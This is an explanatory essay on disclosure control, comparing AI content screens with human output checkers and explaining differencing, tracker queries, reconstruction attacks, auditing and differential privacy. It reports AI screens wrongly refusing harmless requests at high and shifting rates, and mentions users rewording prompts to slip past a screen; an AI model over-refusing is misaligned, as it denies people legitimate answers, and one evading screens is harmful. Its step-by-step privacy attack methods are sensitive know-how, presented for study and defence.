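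The best of the models that read the policy, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, which combines automatic labels with human moderators. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so these scores depend on very few cases. Gemini caught about 18 of the 27 and also flagged about 15 harmless posts. Bluesky's system flagged nothing harmless but missed nearly all of the harmful posts, perhaps because it is set to act only in clear cases. A fixed threshold imposes the same trade-off on a statistics office.

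When Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to short definitions of each harm, the models flagged roughly half as many posts and their F1 scores rose by up to 25%. These models seem to make good use of the extra clauses, although Ritchie worried that a rule with too many clauses would become unworkable.

Fixed categories are still useful. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its policy-reading models. In its hardest test, a model had to label each text correctly under several policies at once, and one mistake counted as a failure. The larger public model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts and an internal OpenAI model on 52.2%. These figures understate how often the models were right on a single policy. If there were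 five policies and mistakes were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only about 47% of the time.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends having a model read a policy when a subject is too subtle for small classifiers, when a developer has too few examples to train one, or when good, explainable labels matter more than speed. This matches the statisticians' finding that fixed rules suit official tables because they are predictable, while research calls for judgement. *Poly-Guard* (2025), which tested 19 screening models in eight domains, suggests that a screen can become unreliable outside the subjects it handles well. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, for example, scored from 28 to 80 out of 100 on F1, depending on the area.

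Judgement also takes longer. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a faster policy-reading screen, found that screens that reason step by step ran more than ten times slower than simple classifiers. OpenAI deals with this by using small classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model should examine. Output checking teams can divide their work similarly, with junior staff or software clearing the routine tables and experienced checkers taking the rest.

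### Would two AI screens agree?

The laboratory could tolerate small differences between its checkers because its strict thresholds left a wide margin. AI screens can vary much more. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports tests in which researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning, or swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", a change that would not affect a competent human checker. On the XSTest benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless items with the original instructions, 49% with the reworded policy and 33% with the letters swapped. On another benchmark, swapping the letters made Gemma 2 9B miss 46% of the harmful items instead of 6%.

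These are small models from 2024, and newer ones seem steadier. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same model more or less detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, and 95% to 96% of its decisions stayed the same. That was a different test, though, and only 2.7% of posts in ordinary traffic were harmful, so changes in the other 4% or 5% of decisions could matter a lot. Two of the newer models also usually agreed with each other. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy, as people also do. For example, one might apply the definition of rudeness while the other applied an exception to it.

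One possible remedy is to decide by precedent. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing past cases with their labels and classifying each new text by a vote among the labels of the most similar cases. The operator changes the policy by relabelling old cases, so the exact wording of a written policy matters less. Majumdar and colleagues tried a related approach, putting earlier decisions in the model's instructions. This worked almost as well as the written policy (an F1 of 0.59 against 0.60), but it cost about three times as much with Gemini and took more than six times as long with open models.

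Output checkers also use precedent. When they meet a new kind of statistic, a specialist decides whether to release it and how colleagues should treat later ones, so in principle each kind needs this decision only once. But a principles-based checker can also decide that a rule gives the wrong answer in a particular case. In these evaluations, a model that overrode its policy would have lost marks, however good its reasons.

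### When a user gets an instant refusal

A principles-based service can set a strict threshold because researchers can object when it blocks a safe output. A chatbot user who gets a refusal usually has nobody to object to, so the operator's one setting has to both block unsafe disclosures and let safe answers through. If the screen is strict, nobody corrects its false refusals. A more intelligent screen makes fewer mistakes, but it doesn't give the user a way to contest them.

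The user can still explain why she is asking. Suppose a system refuses to tell a nurse what dose of a drug would be dangerous, and she replies that she works on a hospital ward. The system may well answer now, and perhaps it should, but someone with worse motives could say the same thing. By contrast, when a researcher says that a small cell is harmless, the service already knows who she is, and the checker can go back to the data. Of the three conditions for an exception, the nurse can credibly judge only whether the answer is important to her. The operator could count how often she asks, unless she opens another account. Neither can easily prove that the answer is harmless.

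She could also keep rewording the question until it gets through. Researchers sometimes do something similar, submitting an awkward output in the hope that it passes, and checkers occasionally tolerate this. An AI operator has more reason to worry, because people with bad intentions also probe a screen by repeatedly rewording their questions.

Instant refusals can be less frustrating than this. LISSY, a service for analysing international income and wealth data, automatically checks the code that researchers submit and immediately tells them whether it can run. It can send doubtful jobs to a person, but it encourages users to change their code instead of waiting. It handled 73,000 jobs in 2018 with a small staff. Statistics Netherlands has taken a step in this direction. Its application, described in *Output checking*, shows researchers as they submit a file whether it meets requirements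 such as the correct format. These systems work without much negotiation because users can find out what the rule is and adapt to it.

Chatbot users often can't predict what a system will refuse. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how AI systems handled material that, in its authors' view, they should rarely refuse. GPT-4.1 most often refused content about political figures, while GPT-5 most often refused content about abortion. Refusals also changed over time without documentation, so a user who had learned what a system refused one month could be wrong the next.

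Giving a reason with each refusal would help. Models that read a policy are well suited to this because they can cite the clause they applied. But OpenAI warns that its models' written reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. A user who received a made-up reason would waste time fixing the wrong thing. A very precise reason could also help someone evade the screen.

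Another option is to answer first and check later. OpenAI sometimes runs its slower internal model in the background, so users don't have to wait and the company can still intervene if it finds a problem. This might work well against someone who harasses people over many messages, but it is much less useful if a single answer reveals a home address, because the user will already have read it.

HDR UK requires health data services to offer appeals, and it also expects consistent decisions and a record of how staff reached each one. An AI operator could do the same and have a person review disputed refusals. Researchers can usually wait the five working days that HBS allows for clearing even a conference abstract, but the nurse probably needs her answer during the same shift. Her appeal would mainly help the next nurse who asks, provided that the operator corrects the screen.

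## How do safe outputs combine to reveal a secret?

A checker can examine two outputs, find nothing wrong with either, and still give away someone's salary. In the SACRO guide, Ritchie imagines a village where 16 people earn £49,125 on average. The researcher decides that the highest earner is an outlier and also calculates an average of £32,400 for the other 15. A reader can turn both averages back into totals:

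16 × £49,125 = £786,000

15 × £32,400 = £486,000

The person she left out must have earned the difference, £300,000.

This is called differencing. Subtracting two statistics whose underlying groups differ by one or a few records exposes those records. Both averages pass a threshold of ten earners. The highest earner has 38% of the village's total, so the first average also passes the ABS's 50% limit on the largest contributor's share. The researcher did nothing unusual, since people often report results with and without an outlier. A reader still has to know whom she left out, but that is probably easy in a village of 16 earners.

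Rounding offers limited protection. If she rounded both averages to the nearest £1,000, the same subtraction would give £304,000. Rounding helps more in large groups, because turning an average into a total multiplies the rounding error by the number of people. In a town of 16,000 earners, averages rounded to the nearest pound could make the answer wrong by almost £16,000. But if two groups of any size differ by one person, exact counts of the people with a characteristic in each group reveal whether that person has it.

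### Hidden cells and overlapping areas

Subtraction can also recover a suppressed figure. Suppose the threshold is five and a row of a table reads 12, blank, 7, with a total of 22. The blank must be 3. Ritchie warns that researchers may forget to adjust the totals when they hide a cell. Even if they remember, another table or an earlier paper may contain the original total.

Hiding two cells doesn't always solve the problem. If a row reads 12, blank, blank, with a total of 20, the missing counts add up to 8. A reader who knows that the researcher hid only counts below five can work out that both are 4, because no other pair of such counts adds up to 8.

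Overlapping geographic areas create the same problem. One researcher might publish figures for a school catchment area, and another for an electoral ward that covers the same streets plus a farmhouse with one resident.

| Area | Residents | With diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| School catchment | 240 | 31 |
| Electoral ward | 241 | 32 |

Suppose two researchers publish counts of people with diabetes for areas that are identical except that one includes a farmhouse where one person lives. If that area's count is higher by one, anyone who compares the two counts can tell that the person in the farmhouse has diabetes. Each count looks safe on its own because it is far above ten, and the researchers may not know of each other's work. *Now an official Eurostat publication*, which announces European guidelines on data for small areas, notes that users often want such figures. The smaller the areas, the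 more likely it is that two sets of boundaries differ by a single household.

A threshold doesn't prevent this, although the ONS's laboratory chose a threshold of ten partly with differencing in mind. In his paper on disclosure control in research environments, Ritchie describes threshold rules as protection against primary disclosure, which is what a reader can learn from one cell alone. He considers totals and similar figures extremely difficult to control because of differencing. Part of the difficulty is the number of combinations, since a hundred outputs make 4,950 pairs and some leaks involve three or more outputs.

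### Questions that get round a minimum

The leaks described so far were accidents. In 1979, *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed how someone could deliberately cause such leaks from a database that answers statistical questions automatically.

One example uses a database of 12 employees at an imaginary university. The system gives counts and totals but never shows individual records, and it refuses any question about fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, a questioner could ask for everyone's total salary, then for the total of everyone except one person, and subtract to find that person's salary.

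The questioner wants the salary of Dodd, the only woman who is a professor of computer science. The system would refuse a direct question, so he asks about two larger groups:

- all five women, who earn $90,000 between them;
- the four women who aren't computer science professors, who earn $75,000.

Dodd therefore earns $15,000. Denning and colleagues call the description of the second group a tracker, because it helps the questioner track someone down.

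This version requires him to know enough about Dodd to describe her, and he needs a new tracker for each new target. A general tracker works for the whole database. If the system refuses questions about fewer than *k* of its *n* records, any group with between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* members will do. In the example, that means between four and eight people, so the seven men qualify. Let *C* be the forbidden group, *T* the tracker, and *q* the total that the system reports for a group:

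q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The men and Dodd together earn $119,000, and the women, including Dodd, earn $90,000. Adding these totals counts every employee once and Dodd twice, so subtracting the men's $104,000 and the women's $90,000 leaves Dodd's salary of $15,000. The system accepts each question because it covers a large group, and the same method works for any small group the system blocks questions about.

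A stricter minimum helps little. If the system answered only questions about groups of four to eight of the 12 people, no general tracker would exist. But a questioner could still learn that Dodd gave $50 to political causes by combining two overlapping groups, the four members of the mathematics department and the eight professors. Denning and colleagues argue that even tighter limits would make the database useless for statistics without making it secure.

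Finding a tracker also seems easy. They cite Jan Schlörer's work on a medical database, in which ten characteristics or fewer identified 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten such facts about a patient could find a tracker for that patient within 1,024 questions, one for each way of splitting up the facts. Schlörer also calculated that often more than 99% of possible groups would work as general trackers, assuming every value in a category is equally common. Nobody had yet made a definitive study of real databases.

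The attack depends on the questioner being able to choose the questions. Someone who reads published research sees only the tables the researchers needed, which is a real protection when there are few tables. The attack also depends on exact answers. If the system added a small random error to each total, the errors in four answers could easily hide one person's salary. But a questioner can ask far more than four questions, so it isn't obvious how large the errors have to be.

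### How accurate is too accurate?

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed in 2003 how safe outputs can combine to reveal a secret. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains their result with a database of *n* people, each of whom has a yes-or-no secret, such as an illness. The attacker knows everything else about them and can ask how many people with certain features have the illness, but can't ask about anyone by name. Each answer is wrong by at most *E*.

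In the first case, the attacker can ask about every possible group. The attacker then guesses whether each person is ill or healthy, in any way that is consistent with all the answers. Dinur and Nissim proved that these guesses are wrong for at most 4*E* people. With 100 people and errors of up to five in the answers, at least 80 guesses are right.

The proof starts with a list that is wrong about 21 people. At least 11 of the mistakes must be of the same kind, such as describing an ill person as healthy. The attacker asked about every group, so one question covered exactly 11 of these people. The true answer was 11, so the system reported at least 6. If the list were right, the true answer would have been 0 and the system could have reported at most 5. The attacker would therefore already have ruled out the list.

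This attack isn't practical, because 100 people form more than a million trillion trillion groups. Dinur and Nissim's second attack needs only about as many questions as there are people, give or take a constant factor, and the groups can be random. The attacker finds a list that fits the answers with linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many constraints at once. With high probability, the result is

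number of people guessed wrongly ≤ constant × E²

If *E* is much smaller than the square root of *n*, then *E*² is much smaller than *n*, and the attacker learns nearly everyone's secret. To prevent this, the errors must be at least about √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so errors of five or ten people in each count would be far too small.

The square root appears because mistakes partly cancel. Suppose a list is wrong about *d* people. In a random group, some of the mistakes make the list's count too high and others make it too low, so the net error is typically around √d, like the gap between heads and tails after *d* coin tosses. An answer accurate to well within √d therefore rules the list out. The remaining lists have √d no larger than about *E*, so they are wrong about at most roughly *E*² people.

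Statistics can still be useful with errors of this size. The errors are about as large as those from surveying a random half of the people, and they shrink relative to the total as the database grows. √n is 1% of the total for 10,000 people and 0.1% for a million.

But they don't guarantee privacy either. Cohen and colleagues point out that an office could publish figures based on a random half of its records. An attacker couldn't reconstruct the omitted half, but the figures might reveal everything about the half the office used.

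The theorem doesn't apply equally to every set of statistics, and some kinds, such as histograms, are safe with smaller errors. But a practical attack still works if a quarter of the answers are badly wrong. Cohen and colleagues quote the general lesson from a textbook by Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth: "overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

Later attacks that extend Dinur and Nissim's assume that the attacker knows everything about everyone except one secret, which may be unrealistic. *Anonymization*, a research review, considers this assumption an important practical limitation. It reports only one known successful reconstruction of this type from real statistics that an organisation had chosen in advance, which the US Census Bureau carried out on its own tables.

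### Rebuilding the 2010 census

When the Bureau released individual records from the 2010 census, it limited them to a 10% sample and named no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It also published tables for individual census blocks, some of which have one resident. It protected those tables by aggregation and by swapping, which means exchanging some households' records between areas before counting. It published more than 150 billion statistics in 180 sets of tables, covering 308.7 million people.

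Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tried to reconstruct individual records from the tables. The figures below come from the version accepted by the *Harvard Data Science Review*. The researchers used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to produce records listing a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not) for each person.

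Combining the tables for the smallest blocks takes no special method. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic. Together the three tables give a description that no single table contains.

On larger blocks, working out people's records takes combining several tables. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The tables show four White people, 12 Black people and no Hispanic people. They also give the number of men and women in each age band, both for the whole block and for each race. Only one set of 16 records fits all of these counts. It includes one man aged 67 to 69, who is White, so anyone who knows a man of that age on the block can learn the race on his record.

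For the whole country, the team used software that searches for whole-number solutions to large sets of equations, then calculated how different any other solution could be. With ages grouped into 38 bands, 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, had only one solution. An outsider could run the same check and so learn which blocks the method had reconstructed exactly. When the team left out two of the 34 sets of tables, both on race, the blocks with only one solution were home to 83 million people, 14 million fewer.

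The census is an extreme case, though. The tables the team used contain some 5 billion independent figures, or about 16 for each person in the country. Dinur and Nissim's practical attack needs roughly as many answers as there are people, so the census was well within its range. A research project on 10,000 patients might release only a few hundred figures. Many of the census tables would also fail a research data centre's threshold, because counts of one are common in small blocks. Full reconstruction therefore seems a much smaller danger for such a centre than differencing, which needs only two figures.

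The reconstructed records match 46.6% of the confidential census responses on all five characteristics if ages must be exact, and 91.9% if ages only have to fall in the right band. *Equitable differential privacy* describes an earlier version of the first figure, 46.48%, as the share of the population that the Bureau "re-identified", but a match on these characteristics doesn't link a record to a name.

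An exact reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a correct answer about a person. The method recovers the file the Bureau used to make its tables, and that file already contained the swapped households. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74% of the reconstructed records match the real responses, even with ages grouped into bands. The man in Yankton is certainly in the file, but he may have lived somewhere else.

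### Does reconstruction beat guessing?

To attach names to the reconstructed records, Abowd and colleagues linked them to lists of people's names, addresses, sex and birth dates. In one test they used lists that companies sold around 2010, many of them inaccurate. In the other they took the same details from the census itself, to represent an attacker with perfect information. They then checked how often the reconstruction gave the named person's correct race and ethnicity.

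With perfect information, the attack correctly identified 208.5 million people, 77.9% of those it linked. A 2021 blog post about the dispute, *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*, reports that Abowd, then the Census Bureau's chief scientist, called an earlier set of results "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming".

Critics replied that a guesser could do about as well. Americans often live near people of the same race, so anyone who knows a person's address can guess the most common race on the block. Francis did this in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) and was right about 75% of the time for 98% of respondents. He used a version of the 2010 tables to which the Bureau had added the random noise it adopted for 2020. He argued that if the noise doesn't stop this guess, the Bureau can't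 regard the guess as a breach, and its success rate was a poor reason to introduce the noise. He limited his claim to race and ethnicity and acknowledged that nobody could guess ages as well.

Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, simulated a population at random from national statistics. By Francis's account, this was roughly as effective as the Bureau's reconstruction. Ruggles added that a private investigator would give up after discovering that most of the reconstructed data were wrong. That is fair if ages must match exactly, because fewer than half of the records then match, but not if they only need to fall in the same age band, because more than nine in ten then do. Abowd and colleagues also object that Ruggles and Van Riper let one common type of record match many people, while the Bureau's team let each record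 match only once.

Muralidhar (2022) raised a different objection in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each gives people different identities. Part of this disagreement may also be about ages. The block tables usually don't determine an adult's exact age, so many reconstructions are possible. When ages are grouped into bands, the calculation for the 97 million people leaves only one. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), a reply to several critics, maintains that Muralidhar's own analysis gives results similar to the Bureau's once the mathematics is corrected.

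Abowd and colleagues accept that guessing does about as well as the reconstruction on average. They argue that the average is the wrong measure, because a correct guess is a breach only if it depends on the person's own census response. Guessing that someone in Lincoln County, West Virginia, is White, as 96.7% of residents are, is inferential disclosure, which statisticians don't try to prevent. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the majority race is right for nine people but always wrong for the Asian resident. The reconstruction can get that person's race right only because their response is in the tables.

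They therefore looked separately at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common on their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age band, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. The table shows how often each method's inferences were right.

| Method | Everyone, purchased lists | Everyone, perfect information | People who stand out, purchased lists | People who stand out, perfect information |
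|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 41.2% | 77.9% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| Guess the block's most common group | 45.9% | 76.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's mix | 39.9% | 66.3% | 20.9% | 20.2% |

This is much better evidence of disclosure than the national rates, which show little on their own, but it has limits. Guessing the majority always fails for people chosen because they aren't in the majority, so the fairer comparison is with guessing in proportion, which is right about 20% of the time. The team also used confidential responses to decide who stood out. A real attacker would have to decide this from the reconstruction, and swapped households might sometimes mislead them. The reconstruction was also correct for only a small share of the population, about 0.7% (2.3 million such people) with perfect information and 0.2% (560,000) with the purchased lists.

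The harm this could do is harder to judge. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's responses. That suggests few people have found such an attack worth the trouble, although a successful attacker would have little reason to publicise it. Neighbours also often know a person's race already.

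Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race only as an illustration. Other census tables cover household relationships and could reveal that a child is adopted, that a couple is in a same-sex marriage, or that more people live in a flat than the lease allows. Guessing these facts from the neighbours would work much less well. The team outlined how to add household relationships to the reconstruction but did not test the method, so nobody yet knows how often it would get them right.

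## What stops outputs from being combined?

A checker can compare each new output with everything the service has already released. In Ritchie's village, a checker with the average for 16 earners on file can compare it with the new average for 15, work out the £300,000 and send the new figure back. This requires a searchable archive that records which people each figure covers. It also takes a lot of time, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of outputs. Checkers therefore depend on researchers to point out the earlier tables that matter.

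Researchers can only point out tables they know about. One might ask for the average earnings of 16 people and another, on a different project, for the average of 15 of them, and both would describe their requests truthfully. A checker with an archive covering both projects might notice that the two averages together reveal the sixteenth person's earnings. But two services can hold copies of the same tax records, and neither service's checker sees what the other has released. Researchers who pool their results get round the check in the same way, whether or not they mean to.

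A service can also limit which groups researchers may use. Suppose it builds every area from the same small blocks, each with at least ten residents. Any two areas then differ by at least one whole block, so nobody can isolate the farmhouse by subtracting a school catchment from an electoral ward. But a researcher who studies schools then has to use an approximate catchment. The blocks also protect only against differences in geography, so a table of all residents and a table of adults for the same area could still differ by one child.

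### Hiding more cells to protect one

Suppose a service hides every count below five and wants to release this table of patients. Only one count is below the limit, but the service has to hide all four marked with an asterisk.

| | North | South | East | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 3* | 14 | 12* | 29 |
| Epilepsy | 11* | 16 | 8* | 35 |
| Psoriasis | 15 | 9 | 21 | 45 |
| Total | 29 | 39 | 41 | 109 |

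If the service hid only the 3, a reader could subtract the other asthma counts from the row total (29 − 14 − 12 = 3). Hiding the 12 as well stops this, but the reader could still get the 3 from the North column (29 − 11 − 15 = 3). So the service also hides the 11, and then it has to hide the 8, because otherwise the reader could work out the 11 from the epilepsy row. Statisticians call hiding the 3 primary suppression and hiding the other counts secondary suppression.

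A reader can now work out only that the North has between 0 and 14 asthma patients. Someone who knows the service's rule can narrow this to 0 to 4 or 10 to 14, because if the number were between 5 and 9, all four hidden counts would be at least 5 and the service would not have hidden them.

This protection means withholding three harmless counts, which cover 31 patients. In larger tables, many patterns of withheld cells are possible, and statistics offices use optimisation software to find one that loses little information. When the figures are amounts of money, the office also has to check that readers can't work out a withheld figure to within a narrow range, because a rival who can place a firm's turnover between £890,000 and £910,000 has little need for the exact figure.

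Secondary suppression fails if any of the hidden counts appears somewhere else. If another paper mentions the eight epilepsy patients in the East, a reader can recover the other three counts by subtraction. The office therefore has to choose which counts to hide in all its linked tables together. It can do this for official statistics, which it plans in advance, but a research service doesn't know what researchers will request next month.

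### When a refusal gives the answer away

A database that answers questions automatically can run these comparisons itself. Before each answer, an auditing program checks whether the answer would reveal someone's value when combined with the earlier ones. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, contrast this with auditing afterwards, which detects a leak too late to prevent it.

The program has to allow for what a questioner knows about the data. In one of Shmatikov's examples, four values satisfy these equations:

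x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

If the values can be any numbers, the equations have many solutions. But suppose each value is 1 for a patient who is ill and 0 for one who is healthy. The last two equations make x and y equal, and the first doesn't allow both to be 1, so x and y are 0 (healthy) and w and z are 1 (ill).

For large sets of yes-or-no records, an exact check can take too long to be practical. One shortcut is to answer only if each patient has a counterpart with the opposite diagnosis who appears in exactly the same questions. Swapping the two diagnoses would leave every answer unchanged, so the answers can't reveal who is ill. The shortcut sometimes blocks safe questions.

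Refusals can also leak information, as Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim showed in *Simulatable Auditing* (2005). Suppose three people have the values *a*, *b* and *c*. A questioner asks for the maximum of all three and gets 9. She then asks for the maximum of *a* and *b*. If that maximum is also 9, the auditor can safely answer, because she can't tell which of the two is 9, and *c* could be anything up to 9. If it is lower, the answer would reveal that *c* is 9, so the auditor refuses. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, she can infer from the refusal that *c* is 9.

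In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, an auditor's refusal to answer reveals three people's values. The questioner learns that the values add up to 15, and the auditor refuses to give their maximum. If the maximum were above 5, many combinations would be possible and the auditor could answer. The maximum must therefore be 5, which means that all three values are 5.

To remedy this, Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim proposed that the auditor decide whether to refuse using only what the questioner already knows. It may use the new question and the earlier questions and answers, but not the confidential values. They call such an auditor simulatable, because the questioner could run the same procedure and predict every refusal. In the example with *a*, *b* and *c*, the auditor considers every answer consistent with the earlier 9. Some of these, such as 7, would reveal *c*, so it always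 refuses. The refusal now reveals nothing new, but the questioner also gets no answer in the cases where one would have been safe.

A simulatable auditor still prevents only what its designers count as a disclosure. If they count only exact values, it may let someone learn a salary to within a pound. Kenthapadi's doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, therefore adds a probabilistic definition that covers partial disclosure. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes a later auditor whose refusals are meant to be safe even when people mix sums, maximums and other kinds of question.

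Users can also pool their answers if the auditor keeps a separate history for each of them. One person can ask for the maximum of three values, a friend can ask for the maximum of two of those values, and they can compare answers. If the auditor keeps one history for everybody, one user's questions can block everyone else's, and the database answers fewer and fewer questions over time.

In a secure research environment, a researcher usually learns nothing about the data from a refusal, because she has already seen them. An AI filter's refusals can reveal information to a chatbot user, who hasn't seen what the answers are based on.

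### The same noise for the same people

An office can also answer every question with a small random error. Under New Zealand's random rounding, a count of 4 becomes 3 two times out of three and 6 one time out of three, so the published figure is correct on average. If the office rounded the count afresh for each table, someone who found it in 30 tables could average the published figures and get close to 4. The office therefore has to round the count for the same group the same way every time.

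The office could store each answer and repeat it whenever the question comes up again. But *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) points out that two differently worded questions can mean the same thing. If the query language is rich enough, no program can always tell whether they do.

The cell-key method avoids this problem because the errors it adds don't depend on the wording. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) uses it with a table of possible errors, as *On the connection between the ABS perturbation methodology and differential privacy* (2023) describes. In outline, each record has a permanent random number, called its key. To publish a count, the software combines the keys of all the records in the group into one number, then uses that number and the true count to look up the error to add, such as +1 or −2. The same group of people always has the same keys, so its count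 always gets the same error.

The errors are small, but the tables no longer quite add up. The total has its own cell key, so a table might show 13 men, 7 women and 21 people. Small errors matter more to people who study small areas. Cameron (2023), in *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints*, tried to build the ABS's noise into a statistical model and found that the published documents don't give enough detail to reproduce the noise exactly. The ABS has good reason to keep some of that detail secret, because anyone who knew the keys could remove the noise.

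Adding the same noise whenever the same people are counted creates another weakness. Suppose again that a ward consists of a school catchment plus a farmhouse with one resident. If the resident doesn't have diabetes, the people with diabetes in the two areas are the same people, so the two published counts must be equal. If the counts differ, the resident must have diabetes. With errors from −2 to +2, all equally likely, the counts for a resident with diabetes would differ 84% of the time. Restricting everyone to the same building blocks would protect the resident in this case, but the noise barely does.

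Averaging can also still work. Asghar and Kaafar (2019), in *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms*, studied the type of noise used in TableBuilder, the ABS's online service for census tables. The general idea is to split the same group in many ways and average the totals. An attacker asks how many men and how many women are in the group and adds the two answers, then does the same for people under 40 and people 40 or over. Each pair has the same true total, but the errors differ because the pieces contain different people.

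If the errors range from −2 to +2, all equally likely, the sum of a pair of counts has a standard deviation of 2. The average of 100 such sums has a standard deviation of only 0.2, so rounding it to the nearest whole number gives the true count about 99% of the time. Splits that produce a very small group won't work, because the service reports zero for those groups. Keeping the range of the errors secret doesn't help much, since Asghar and Kaafar's attack begins by finding it.

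*Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) used linear programming, the method behind Dinur and Nissim's practical attack, against Diffix, a service that adds noise to its answers. In the paper's simulations with 100 people and noise with a standard deviation of 4, the attack was right about more than 95% of the people after 1,150 questions and more than 99% after 2,050. A service's operators could notice or limit so many questions about 100 people, but to set a sensible limit they need to know how much each answer reveals.

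### A budget for all the answers

Differential privacy puts a number on this. Let *M* be the procedure that produces an output, including its random noise. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that are identical except that one contains an extra person's record. *M* is differentially private with privacy loss ε if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *S*,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

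When ε is 0, the output doesn't depend on anyone's record, which makes it useless. When ε is 1, including a person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about 2.7. An attacker who was 50% sure that the person's record was in the data could become at most 73% sure. This limit holds even if the attacker knows everybody else's record, so it covers the well-informed attackers whom critics of reconstruction attacks consider unrealistic.

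To publish a count, an office can add noise from the Laplace distribution, in which an error of size *x* has the probability density

e^(−|x|/b) / 2b

One extra person changes a true count by at most 1, which changes the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most e^(1/b). To keep that factor within e^ε, the office sets b = 1/ε. The noise then has a standard deviation of √2 × b, or about 1.4 if ε is 1.

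If the office publishes two counts, each with its own noise, the two factors multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The privacy losses therefore add up, and an office can set a privacy budget, the total loss it will allow across all releases from a dataset. If a budget of 1 is split equally among 20 counts, each count gets an ε of 0.05. Then *b* is 20, the standard deviation is about 28, and roughly one error in twenty will be larger than 60. Errors of this size hardly matter in a count of 40,000 people, but they would ruin most of the tables in a study of a few hundred patients.

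An office can sometimes add less noise. If the 20 counts cover separate groups, such as age bands, an extra person changes only one count, so each count can have the full budget and a standard deviation of 1.4. This is why histograms are safe with small errors. An office can also use a looser definition, which adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side of the formula. This makes little difference with 20 counts. With 10,000 counts and a δ of one in a million, the standard deviation falls from about 14,000 to roughly 500 under a standard formula. For a database of 10,000 people, this is still well above the errors of about 100 needed under the reconstruction theorem.

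The ABS's noise can meet only the looser definition because its errors are capped. If errors never exceed 2, the office can publish 12 when the true count is 10 but not when it is 9. No value of ε allows for an output that is possible with one count and impossible with the other. The ABS research shows how to build ε and δ into the table of errors.

Totals are much harder to protect than counts, because one contributor can change a total by a large amount. In the industry where twelve firms turn over £1,000,000 between them, the largest accounts for £900,000. If the office has to allow for a firm with a turnover of £1,000,000, then with an ε of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about £1.4 million, which is more than the whole industry's turnover. The office could reduce the standard deviation to about £141,000 by counting at most £100,000 from any firm, but the total before noise would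 then be £200,000, a fifth of the industry's actual turnover.

Despite these drawbacks, the budget protects against combinations that nobody foresaw. Suppose the office publishes the two diabetes counts for the ward and the catchment, and gives each an ε of 0.5. The noise in the difference between them then has a standard deviation of 4, which easily hides one resident. The protection holds whether one person or twenty receive the outputs, as long as every release draws on the same budget. But if two services hold copies of the same records and each uses a budget of 1, the people in the data face a total privacy loss of up to 2, possibly without either service knowing.

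Differential privacy's guarantee covers one person's record. If five members of a household share a secret, the limit on what outputs reveal about them as a group is five times as loose. The guarantee also does not prevent inferential disclosure.

For a secure research environment, the main difficulty is that the budget runs out. The ONS's laboratory handled about ten requests every working day at its busiest. If each request contained one count and they all used the same dataset, a year's work would come to about 2,500 counts. With a total budget of 1, simple Laplace noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 3,500. The service could use the looser definition or set a larger budget, but it would still have to ration results before it knew which would matter. The method suits an office that plans its tables in advance, and it can also suit AI model training, where each step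 uses part of the budget.

### Did the noise spoil the 2020 census?

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, adding noise to the counts and then adjusting them so that none were negative and the figures for smaller areas agreed with those for larger ones. The adjustments don't weaken the privacy guarantee, but they can distort the figures. For example, changing negative counts to zero tends to raise the counts for very small groups.

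Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other options that stopped the reconstruction attack, not because of its mathematical appeal. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau also set the amount of noise to keep the data as useful as possible at a level of risk it could accept. If so, the formal guarantee for 2020 was weaker than the term "differential privacy" might suggest.

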